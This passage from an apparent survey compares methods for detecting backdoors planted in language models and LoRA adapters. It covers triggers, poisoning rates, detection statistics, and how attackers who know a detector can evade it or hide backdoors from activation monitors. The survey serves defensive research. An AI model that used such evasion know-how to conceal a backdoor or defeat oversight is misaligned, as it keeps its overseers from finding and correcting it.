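At first, Khilar found no false positives, but all the clean models had the same training settings. When Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the learning rate, two of them scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models, none of six clean models exceeded the threshold, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. Defenders often don't know a supplier's training settings, so they would need this correction, and other differences in training might require further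 ones.

An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the method. In one of Khilar's tests, such an attacker kept the trigger from ranking first overall without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first at some point in every network, so a defender who examined several candidates per model might find it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause. In another test, the method failed on all 16 models because the evidence lay outside the layers it reads.

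The high scores are also only a by-product of the backdoor. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The main results cover models of up to about half a billion parameters, a single task, and data in which an eighth of the prompts carried the trigger. Khilar sees the results as an example of Kaneko's argument that poisoning can install only learnable triggers, and says they don't contradict the proofs about cryptographic backdoors.

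### Probing adapters with likely phrases

Many people customise a public model by downloading an adapter, a small file of changes to the model's weights. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors in adapters for detecting prompts that try to hijack a language model. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference in the style used for internet standards. It made the classifier label malicious prompts as harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked every time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without the poisoned examples.

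Lelle's detector puts each of 21 probe phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the classifier labels the result harmless. It then calculates the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A large gap indicates that one phrase has an unusual effect, and a high average indicates that many do. The table shows how many of 30 backdoored adapters each measure detected.

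| Probe phrases | Caught by the gap | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 21 phrases, including the real trigger | 30 | 30 |
| 20 phrases, without the trigger but with other RFC references | 30 | 30 |
| 15 phrases, with no RFC references | 25 | 26 |

The detector doesn't need the exact trigger, because the model learned to respond to RFC references in general. In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, other RFC references with section numbers activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while similarly structured references to other standards activated it only 17% of the time. The adapters that the 15 phrases missed all had weak backdoors, trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

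Which phrases count as close to the trigger depends on the model. Llama 3.2 learned from the same training data to respond to the token "per", so its backdoor activated 85–90% of the time on "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", a phrase Lelle had included as a meaningless control. A defender who had studied only the first model would have no reason to probe for words starting with "per". When the trigger was instead a made-up administrator's override, none of the other types of phrase activated the backdoor, and the gap failed completely as a detector.

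The detector had no false positives because Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to pass the four clean adapters in the test. Applying the same thresholds to a larger Qwen model and to Llama gives better evidence. With other RFC references among the probes, the detector flagged all nine backdoored adapters and passed both clean ones. The measurements also cover only one kind of error, so a backdoor that made harmless prompts look malicious would need a separate test.

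Lelle also tried to detect the backdoors from the adapters' weights, by measuring how unevenly the changes were spread over the network. This separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, its AUROC was only 0.65, because different random starting weights affected the measurement more than the poison did. The larger model also needed fewer poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, about 15 compared with 23. These results give some reason to doubt that Khilar's method would work on much larger models, although that method uses a different statistic.

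### Comparing activations with those of a clean model

Some triggers have no fixed words to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but answers ordinary questions about the books normally. Their detector compares the suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, with those of a public model that they assume is clean.

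The two models would normally differ on every prompt, so the defender first fine-tunes the public model to reproduce the suspicious model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and ranks them by how much the activations differ. On prompts that activated the Harry Potter backdoor, the activations differed by an average of 204 standard deviations more than on harmless prompts. On related prompts that didn't activate it, they differed by 3.7 standard deviations more, so these prompts could point the defender towards the trigger.

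Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and scored how close to the top the relevant groups came, with 1 being perfect. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest score was for the sleeper agent with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, an arbitrary string with few related prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to contain such groups, without which the defender would have nothing to find.

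A ranking also doesn't tell the defender whether the model has a backdoor, since some prompts will rank highest for a clean model too. Haselhorst and colleagues tested one attacker who knew the method and tried to make the suspicious model resemble the public one. The attacker couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but other attackers might do better.

Activations can also be used for input detection. All the detectors tested in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) had an AUROC above 0.94 on a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, once the model had learned the backdoor well. The existing methods did worse on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, even though the backdoor still worked perfectly. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on activations in the same way, remained nearly perfect.

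### The detectors compared

The researchers used different models and backdoors, so the results in this table don't rank the detectors.

| Detector | Access needed | Backdoor assumed | Reported result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | Fixed trigger that the model has memorised, preferably with a fixed response | 36 of 41 fixed-response and 5 of 6 insecure-code models detected; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Trigger missing from the leaked text or outranked by pieces of the response |
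| BAIT, as tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's token probabilities | Fixed response | 43–92% detected in three model families | Other strings score higher than the true response; slow with large vocabularies |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Ability to run the model | Known harmful behaviour, with the trigger on the list of candidates | Trigger found wherever the backdoor was effective | Cannot find a trigger that isn't on the list |
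| Weight reading (Khilar) | Weights, original model and several clean fine-tuned versions | Trigger words that leave a trace in the early layers | Part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Attackers who know the statistic; untested on large models |
| Adapter probing (Lelle) | Ability to run the adapter on its task | Trigger similar to one of the probe phrases | 30 of 30 detected with similar phrases, 25–26 without | Weak backdoors and triggers unlike any probe |
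| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean public model | Behaviour absent from ordinary prompts, with related prompts in the test set | Ranking scores of 0.40–0.85, against 0.17–0.31 for random order | Weaker for arbitrary strings; gives no verdict on the model |
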